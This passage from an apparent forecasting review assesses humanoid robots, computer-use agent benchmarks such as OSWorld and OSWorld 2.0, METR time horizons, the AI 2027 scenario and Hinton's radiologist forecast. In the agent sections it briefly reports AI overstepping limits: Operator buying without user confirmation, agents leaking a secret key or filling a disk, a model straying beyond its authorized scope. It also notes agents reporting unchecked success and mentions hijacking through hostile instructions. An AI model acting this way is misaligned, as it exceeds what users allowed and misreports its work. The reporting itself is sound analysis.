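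Developers reply that the main obstacle is generalization, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes it as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity. On this view, a robot can be useful without humanlike hands, and the company's robots have made beds and cleared dishes with two-finger grippers. Figure also calls generalization a data problem. Its jump from 9% to 56% is the best evidence for that claim, since the dataset behind the improvement records human behavior and presumably contains little about touch.

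That result makes it hard to argue that such data is useless. It has less bearing on Brooks's forecast, because tidying a room and making a bed require little fine finger work. Threading a needle or taking one coin from a pocket full of them would be a better test. The companies' decisions give him some support, since Figure and 1X have both added touch sensors and Tesla still considers the hand its main hardware problem. Brooks is probably right that human hands will remain far better than robot hands for years, but many chores may not require hands that good. His forecast will be hard to judge in 2036, because there is no set standard for what counts as "pathetic."

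Brooks also forecasts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. A walking robot keeps its balance by moving constantly, so the usual emergency button, which cuts power to the motors, can make it fall on the person who pressed it. Brooks estimates that the danger rises roughly with the cube of the weight. By that rule, Figure's 61 kg robot would be about eight times as dangerous as the 30 kg NEO, although it would fall from standing with only about twice the energy, since the two are nearly the same height. Even NEO would land with about the energy of a 25 kg sack dropped from one meter, though its padded body would soften the impact somewhat.

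Making robots lighter reduces the danger from falls, but it also limits what they can lift. Brooks points out that a small robot can't steady an elderly person getting out of bed, although care at home is one of the main arguments for building humanoids. A robot's strength is another risk. Figure's former head of product safety claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he warned that its robot was strong enough to break a human skull. Figure denies the allegations.

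Wheels would remove much of the danger of falling, and Physical Intelligence's test robots already have them. Brooks expects successful "humanoids" to end up with wheels, and often two-finger grippers, but to keep the name. He therefore disagrees with Physical Intelligence less than it first appears, and mainly criticizes companies that promise walking robots with humanlike hands.

Some of his other criticisms may already be out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes and that every company planned to use teleoperation in customers' homes. Figure now claims five hours per charge, and its home trial tested what the AI model could do.

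### A skeptical forecast that failed

In 2024 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecasters expected investors to wait for evidence of useful products, but they invested on the chance that general-purpose robots would eventually work.

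The article attributes most of the increase to Figure, which raised more than $1 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. That seems to overstate Figure's contribution. Figure also raised $675 million in 2024, so if both totals include its funding, investment in other companies rose from about $0.7 billion to about $2 billion. The forecast would have failed without Figure.

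The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, predicted more narrowly that in 2026 humanoids for the home would be "all demo and very little product". His forecast concerned what companies would deliver rather than what investors would fund, and as of November 2026 it looks correct.

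## Reliable use of ordinary computer software

Scores on the best-known test of using office software and websites rose about as fast as forecasters expected and passed the human baseline by the end of 2025. On longer and more realistic tasks, though, the best agents of late 2026 still fail more often than they succeed. Using software should be much easier for an AI system than tidying a kitchen, because the system doesn't have to handle physical objects and developers can let it practice on virtual computers that they reset after every mistake.

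### How an agent operates a computer

An agent of this kind works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, and its AI model chooses an action, such as typing a word or clicking 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The agent carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or the agent reaches a step limit. Some agents also get an accessibility tree, a text list of on-screen buttons and boxes that many programs provide for blind users.

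Suppose an office manager asks an agent to copy three figures from a supplier's email into a spreadsheet and save it in the accounts folder. Each step can go wrong:

1. **Finding the email.** There may be two with the same subject, the later one correcting the earlier.
2. **Reading the figures.** The agent may copy the total before tax instead of the total after tax.
3. **Choosing the cell.** A click a few pixels too low puts the figure in the wrong row.
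4. **Typing the figure.** If the supplier writes 1.250 for one thousand two hundred and fifty, as many Europeans do, the spreadsheet may store one and a quarter.
5. **Saving the file.** A message about file formats may cover the window, or the program may save a copy in a different folder.
6. **Checking the result.** The agent may report success without looking.

Most of these mistakes would be harder to notice than a mug broken by a household robot, because the agent would keep working and produce a spreadsheet that looks finished. The manager might not find the error for months.

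### OSWorld scores and the forecasts

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of computer use. It has 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop with programs such as Chrome and the LibreOffice office suite. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one program, and 30 are impossible, and the right response to those is to say so. A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed about 72% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes.

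The best of the first models, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, completed 12%. No model working from screenshots alone reached 6%.

People made at least three dated forecasts of later scores. Respondents to the AI Digest survey discussed earlier made one when the record was 24.5%. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, contains the other two.

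| Forecast | Score | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | 60% | End of 2025 | Just under 62% on September 29, 2025 | Three months early |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2025 agents | 65% | End of August 2025 | 70% on October 3, 2025 | About a month late |
| *AI 2027*, early-2026 agents | 80% | About the end of April 2026 | 83.5% by June 2026 | On time, or up to two months late |

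In July 2025 the 65% forecast looked badly wrong, because the record was only 45.2%, as *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) pointed out. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, but mostly agreed that the result should lengthen people's timelines slightly. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then came close to the target, and four days later Agent S3, an agent built on GPT-5, passed it. At the end of December the record was 72.6%, about a quarter of a percentage point above the human baseline.

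The survey respondents were therefore somewhat too cautious, and the scenario was slightly too bold. Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and found that those with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that more effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought it needed visual skills that language models lacked. The high forecasts were closer, though partly because an agent can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen.

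Scores have kept rising since. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, put the record at 90.2% in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run using only screenshots.

### What an OSWorld score leaves out

Epoch AI examined every OSWorld task and found that about 15% require only a terminal (a window for typed commands). In another 30%, the agent can replace most of the clicking with short programs. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this by hand or with a menu, but an agent can write a few lines of Python.

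The tasks are also short. Most take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, and only 12% take more than 20. A typical task is to fill the background of an open picture with green.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the agent has to find a rental car at Boston's airport for certain dates, and the checking script rejects any pick-up time other than noon, although the instructions don't mention noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit", and the script accepts a spreadsheet too small to read. Many other instructions are ambiguous. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a request to align a text box on a slide was clear enough to be fair.

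The script usually checks only the final state, so an agent can pass after doing something unwise on the way. Some newer tests also check the steps the agent took. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes one of them, WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks whose graders also inspect the agent's screenshots, logs and actions.

In July 2025 the OSWorld team revised most of the test's tasks to correct errors and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. Some of the jump in AI scores from 45% in July to 70% in October may come from these corrections. The human baseline of 72% comes from students who attempted the original tasks. They might have scored well above that on the corrected ones, in which case AI passed them later than December 2025.

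These flaws did not hold scores down for long. One commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* expected scores to stall around 70%, because about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites that keep changing. That forecast was too low by at least 20 points. The current record is probably close to the highest score the test allows.

### Tasks that take an hour or more

In June 2026 the OSWorld team published a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original.

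One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, fill in an old-fashioned claims website, find receipts in the user's email and match them to bank charges. It also needs the employee's personal details, which appear only in a previous claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent should also stop and ask about an inconsistency that only the user can settle. A second AI model plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

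Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The *partial score* is the average share of the credit that an agent earns, and *full completion* is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. Full completion matters because a partly finished task, such as an expense claim, is useless in most offices. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It must have earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it didn't finish.

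Newer models do much better. The June figures below come from Yuan and colleagues. The November figures come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a copy of the rankings published by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test.

| Model | Results as of | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 27.3% | 62.7% |
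| Muse Spark 1.3 | November 2026 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | November 2026 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is not directly comparable with the much lower full-completion figures. Claude Opus 5, at a lower effort setting, had almost the same partial score, 73.1%, and fully completed a third of the tasks. Astra's full-completion rate is probably between 30% and 45%.

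The top result also calls for some caution. The rankings list Claude Opus 5 a second time, with the same settings, at only 31.4%, without explanation. The exact top score, 44.33%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97. If the run left out 11 tasks and those count as failures, the score falls to about 40%. Even the lowest of these figures is one and a half times the June record, so progress over five months was fast.

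### Why the agents fail

Task length partly explains the low scores. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Each of these groups is small, because there are only 108 tasks in all. But the same models complete about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, so something besides length must make even the shorter new tasks hard.

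Yuan and colleagues found that the agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They rarely had trouble clicking or writing code. They did worst when they had to work out something they hadn't been told, such as which of two conflicting records was current. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes. The rule that made long chores hard for household robots applies here too, because an agent that doesn't check its earlier steps can't recover from a mistake in one of them.

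Some agents caused damage while making progress. One filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio files when it had about 398 MB of space left. Another uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key.

The agents are also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and $196 per completed task. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, a person would do the median task for $64. The agents' price will presumably fall, and a half-finished task may save someone work, but in June there was no clear saving.

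There are also fair objections to this test. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the relevant professions from videos and manuals. Two people completed each task during quality checks, so the tasks are possible, but the checks did not measure how often an office worker would pass all 27 checkpoints on the first attempt. Agents also have different tools. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent typed commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, while most of the official results come from agents that only operate the screen.

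As on OSWorld 2.0, scores are low on MBABench 2.0, which has 101 expert-written tasks about building financial models in spreadsheets. The best result that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, by GPT-6 Astra.

### Succeeding every time

All these scores are averages, and an average doesn't show whether an agent that files an expense claim correctly today will do so next month. Researchers measure this by running the same task several times. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

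- the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, five attempts give a 99.97% chance of at least one success and a 33% chance that all five succeed. The first figure is useful when someone can easily recognize a good result and discard the rest, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. An office manager who delegates the weekly figures to an agent needs it to succeed every time. To have a 95% chance of completing 50 weeks without an error, the agent would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

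The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail at every task. An agent could score 80% by always succeeding on four tasks out of five and always failing on the fifth. Its chance of repeating a success would then be 100%, and the manager would soon learn not to delegate the fifth task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two agents with a measure of consistency. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and an agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its runs at every task scores 0.36, and one that gets the same result every time it repeats a task, whether success or failure, scores 1.

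Consistency is one of twelve measures in the study, which covers 15 models on two benchmarks. Others show how much performance drops when a tool breaks or the request is reworded, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. All the leading companies' models were at a similar level.

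This is the best evidence that reliability has lagged behind ability, but part of the lag may come from how the study defines reliability. An agent that fails every task every time counts as perfectly consistent. If a new model raises the success rate on some hard tasks from 5% to 50%, its consistency on them falls from 0.81 to zero, although most customers would call that an improvement. The researchers deliberately chose measures that don't depend on ability, but a flat trend in reliability is then partly what one would expect while models are learning new tasks. The study also predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

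The results for confidence matter more in practice. If an agent files 100 claims and gets 80 right, somebody who doesn't know which 20 are wrong has to check all 100. If the agent could flag 25 claims as doubtful, and those included every error, that person would have to check only those 25, even though the agent was no more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues identify consistency and this ability to predict failure as the areas that most need research.

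Small changes to the screen layout that a person would hardly notice can also affect an agent's performance. When OpenAI tested the model behind Operator, its first computer-use product, it moved the bar of program icons from the left side of the screen to the right because the model did better that way, according to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025).

### Products and their users

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 and a more capable successor, ChatGPT agent, that July. The announcement of ChatGPT agent opened with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. OpenAI published several benchmark results for ChatGPT agent, but none for OSWorld.

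*AI 2027* predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be advertised as personal assistants but "struggle to get widespread usage". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges that this happened. This is fairly weak evidence, because the group was grading its own forecast and gives no user numbers. But it also notes that Claude Code, an agent for programmers, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. So people were willing to pay for agents, but not yet for ones that book trips. One likely reason is that programmers can run automatic tests on an agent's work, while travelers have no comparable way to find out that an agent chose the wrong dates.

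Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. They also describe a case in which Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, although OpenAI had added a confirmation step to prevent unauthorized purchases.

The OSWorld scores arrived early or slightly late. Reliable use of ordinary software remains unmet, but it cannot be called late because none of these forecasts gave it a date. *AI 2027* expected this gap between scores and reliability. Alongside its 80% forecast, it described the agent as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", which fits the OSWorld 2.0 results rather well.

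For now, users manage agents by answering confirmation requests. Web pages and emails can contain hostile instructions intended to hijack an agent, which is another reason for a person to approve purchases, messages and deletions. These requests protect the user from serious mistakes, but they also mean the user can't walk away. If an agent takes 20 minutes to book a trip and stops four times for approval, many people would rather book it themselves.

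## Agents that complete long tasks unattended

Several forecasts from 2024 and 2025 described agents that would work more like employees than assistants, taking on projects lasting days or weeks and completing them without supervision. By late 2026, agents had completed some very long programming jobs, but people still intervened in much of the work.

### The forecasts

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive came close to promising working agents within the year. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025, and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", a miss would count for much less than the miss on Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis. On a modest reading, agents did join the workforce, since programmers were handing them whole pieces of work by the end of that year. But no agent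 on sale in 2025 could hold a job without a person directing it, so this part of the forecast was only partly met. Judging whether agents changed companies' output requires evidence from companies' results, not agents' test scores.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027. A company would onboard it like a new employee, and it would message colleagues, use the same software as they do, and spend weeks completing a big project alone. He acknowledged that his forecast could be far off and that progress might stop at expert chatbots.

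Aschenbrenner thought models still had to learn about the company they worked for, use a computer, and think about one problem for a long time. To quantify the last of these, he equated 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that models write in, with a minute of human thought. At that rate, the models of 2024 could make good use of a few minutes of thought, or a few hundred tokens, and a million tokens is about a month of full-time work. Agents in 2026 can use millions of tokens on a job that a person would finish in a day or two, so more thinking was evidently not enough.

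*AI 2027* was more pessimistic about agents in the short run, although it expected superhuman AI soon afterwards. In the scenario, the agents of mid-2025 are unreliable, but many companies find uses for them. In early 2026 the best model can use almost every programming language but does badly at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. By late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

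A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also ends at the close of 2027. It lists ten tasks, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description and producing a Pulitzer-caliber book with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus also predicted that no single system would be able to do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

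### How METR fits a time horizon

The most widely used measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long each task in a set takes skilled people, mostly by timing them. The tasks are largely in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds to more than a day. Each model then attempts each task, usually several times, and software scores most of the results.

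Models tend to succeed less often as the human time increases. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a task takes a person and p(t) the model's chance of success. The fit chooses the values of h and b that best match the successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, b, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

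A 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a skilled person 16 hours. The agent itself may finish in one hour or give up after ten minutes. METR usually times people who are new to the project, and someone who had worked on it for years might need far less time.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
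| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, a correction to METR's method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the time horizon doubled about four times in the 13 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the test of Mythos Preview.

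Some forecasters who follow these figures closely expected slower growth. *Hurtling through 2026* forecast the 50% horizon in mid-January 2026, and by early March the forecast already looked too low. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. All three work at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, and they wrote that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected.

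### Half the time, or four times in five

The 80% horizon is much shorter. In May 2026 the best one on METR's chart was about three hours.

Taken at face value, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours determine the whole curve. With t/h = 3/16 and p = 0.8, b is about 0.83. The agent would then fail about 9% of tasks that take a person an hour. Its 95% horizon would be about 27 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be less than four minutes.

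The last figure deserves little trust, because METR's curve isn't designed to describe very high success rates, and a few badly written short tasks could produce it. But it illustrates why someone using an agent with a 16-hour horizon may still check its work after half an hour.

METR's automatic scoring can also pass work that an employer would reject. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready for the projects to accept without changes. Some of the passing code, for example, lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. Newer models are much better at programming, but a test that checks only whether code runs would still miss these faults.

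METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. METR has few tasks that take a person several days, and the best models now solve most of the shorter ones, so the result depends heavily on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

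More long tasks would help, but making each one requires paying skilled people for days of work. So "at least 16 hours" reflects the limit of the test as much as the model's ability, and METR's chart can't show whether agents have since reached a week.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. For each numerical forecast, it compares the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the group published the scenario in April 2025. The scenario has the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI took until October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the forecast pace.

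In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress during 2025 had been about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group averaged the 15 forecasts by category so that the seven about computing power wouldn't dominate. Weighting every forecast equally would have given 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average. Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions seemed to be on schedule.

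In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as its working figure. Part of the increase may come from the new grading, which leaves out the old benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, one of which missed badly. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by then, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

These percentages are only a rough guide for adjusting dates, because they average quantities as different as revenue, computing power and public attention, and the forecasters chose those quantities themselves. At 75% of the scenario's pace, what the group calls an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. To qualify, a system must be useful enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software, which is a much higher standard than completing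 a long task half the time.

The 80% horizon seemed to be on schedule in early 2026. The group calculated that it was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its 2025 model, counting only runs that reached superhuman coding by March 2027. The horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error.

The same model predicted much faster growth during 2026, with the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. The horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to get there from three hours in May. It probably hasn't grown that fast, though METR couldn't measure a horizon that long.

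Agents are later than the most enthusiastic people promised, but the 80% horizon in May matched or beat some of the forecasts that panels had made for 2026.

Forecasters also disagree about how long the horizon must become before coding needs no people. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Growing from three hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take more than nine doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take until mid-2029, unless the pace increases. By August the group thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

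It now prefers to look at how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version of this method assumes that the extra speed (the speed multiple minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI doubled programmers' speed in August 2026, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, reaching that level around May 2028.

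But the starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average speedup of four times, though employees of an AI company may well overestimate it. Starting from 1.04 and keeping everything else the same would move the date to 2030.

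### Freelance projects and office tasks

People can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will replace workers. Epoch AI notes that this is an important difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for agents. Tests based on paid work can address part of this disagreement.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including product animations, architectural drawings, audio editing, games and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of nearly 29. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's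 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, later succeeded on nine (3.75%). Nearly half of the failed deliverables in the first round were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete, and some files didn't open properly.

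Around the time of the first results, the 50% horizon on METR's tasks was more than three hours, so a success rate of 2.5% is lower than the length of the projects alone would suggest. One reason is that much of the work is visual, and an agent that writes excellent code may be unable to tell that a chair in its animation has sunk into the floor. The judges also compare the whole result with a paid professional's work. The index is therefore a poor estimate of how agents would perform in accounting or customer support. It is easier than freelancing in one respect, because it leaves out projects that need discussion with the client.

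These scores are also old for this field. OSWorld 2.0 scores rose quickly during 2026, and agents may have improved on freelance projects as well. But a drop-in remote worker would have to succeed on most projects, and the 2025 agents' success rate of 3.75% would have to double four times to reach 60%.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study by MIT researchers, reports much more encouraging results. The researchers turned thousands of entries from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, into text tasks and had workers from the relevant occupations judge the models' answers. In mid-2024, models gave acceptable answers to about half of the tasks that would take a person three or four hours. By autumn 2025, the share was about 65%.

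That is far better than METR found for models of the same age. In mid-2024 METR's 50% horizons were still measured in minutes. The MIT researchers also found that success declined only gradually as tasks got longer, so they expect AI to improve on many kinds of work at once. METR's curves are steeper, which suggests sudden gains on tasks of a particular length.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the MIT study, a model gets the necessary information in a prompt and writes one answer, such as a training plan or a letter to a supplier. It doesn't have to find the supplier's last three emails, notice that one contradicts the contract, or update the order system. An "acceptable" answer also only had to be minimally sufficient, and workers rated fewer answers above that level. The study shows that models can do a lot of the writing in office jobs, but it provides little evidence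 about whether they can do the rest unattended.

### Long jobs that agents finished

Some of the best evidence that agents can work unattended for long periods comes from software. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A project of that size would ordinarily take a team of programmers months.

A port suits agents unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do and the existing tests catch many mistakes automatically. Anthropic had also bought Bun in December 2025, so the people in charge had a strong incentive to make the port succeed and good access to the models. The 11 days measure calendar time, not how often a person corrected the agents or chose their next task. Still, the agents were porting a real product, and the task was much longer than any METR can measure.

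Mathematics offers similar cases, since proofs are also easy to check. *Hurtling through 2026* mentions news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems. Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. At first he thought the news clearly refuted his prediction, but after a closer look he found the case more ambiguous.

### Research with people still in charge

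Open-ended research rarely comes with a finished program to copy or a proof to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

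Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have favored their own way of answering the question, but they were also best placed to notice a weak experiment. METR's tasks mostly measure engineering, so an agent with a very long time horizon could still produce research that nobody wants to publish.

OpenAI says it has reached a more modest goal that it set itself. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

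That figure covers only the successes, so the share of all such tasks that agents finished alone must be lower. If agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without help. Some interventions may have been trivial, such as answering a question, and a researcher who spends ten minutes on an eight-hour task still saves most of a day. But an intern that needs help on most of its successful assignments isn't yet working unattended. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

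Agents can greatly speed up a company without working alone. In autumn 2026, three METR staff who studied Anthropic's work from the inside estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would mean AI was raising progress to about 1.7 times its normal speed, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 75% from August averaged many other things, so the two results don't conflict. But at the bottom of METR's range, progress would be only about 1.2 times its normal speed, so the five-month lead depends on a very uncertain number.

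Because of that estimate, all of the forecasters behind the update now expect AI to match a company's entire staff of human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of it happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks that some people are overreacting to the METR report, and that others should have changed their minds months earlier, when the AI companies described the same acceleration.

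Anyone who leaves an agent alone for a week must also trust it not to do things nobody asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). By mid-November, OpenAI had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

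## Radiologists

The best-known forecast that AI would replace a profession concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made it in 2016 at a Toronto conference, which its organizer, Creative Destruction Lab, dates to October 27. He gave two time limits, five years and ten, and both have passed.

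### What Hinton said

Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". He added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him making almost the same forecast to the New Yorker the next year.

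The statement combines three claims:

- AI will read scans better than radiologists by October 2021, or perhaps October 2026.
- Hospitals will need fewer radiologists. Hinton didn't quite say this, but the coyote makes little sense otherwise.
- Medical schools and hospitals should stop training radiologists.

By late 2026 AI read some kinds of scan better than radiologists, so Hinton's claim about reading is partly met. His claim about jobs is unmet. His claim about training is advice, so this report doesn't assess it as a milestone, but following it would have done a lot of harm. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, thinks Hinton was qualified to predict what AI could diagnose but not to say how many radiologists a country should train.

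Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. On another occasion, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes, he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five-year forecast would extend it to October 2031.

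### More radiologists, and still too few

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the medical news company Medscape. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives $520,000, probably for 2024, and says it was 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was a little over 10%.

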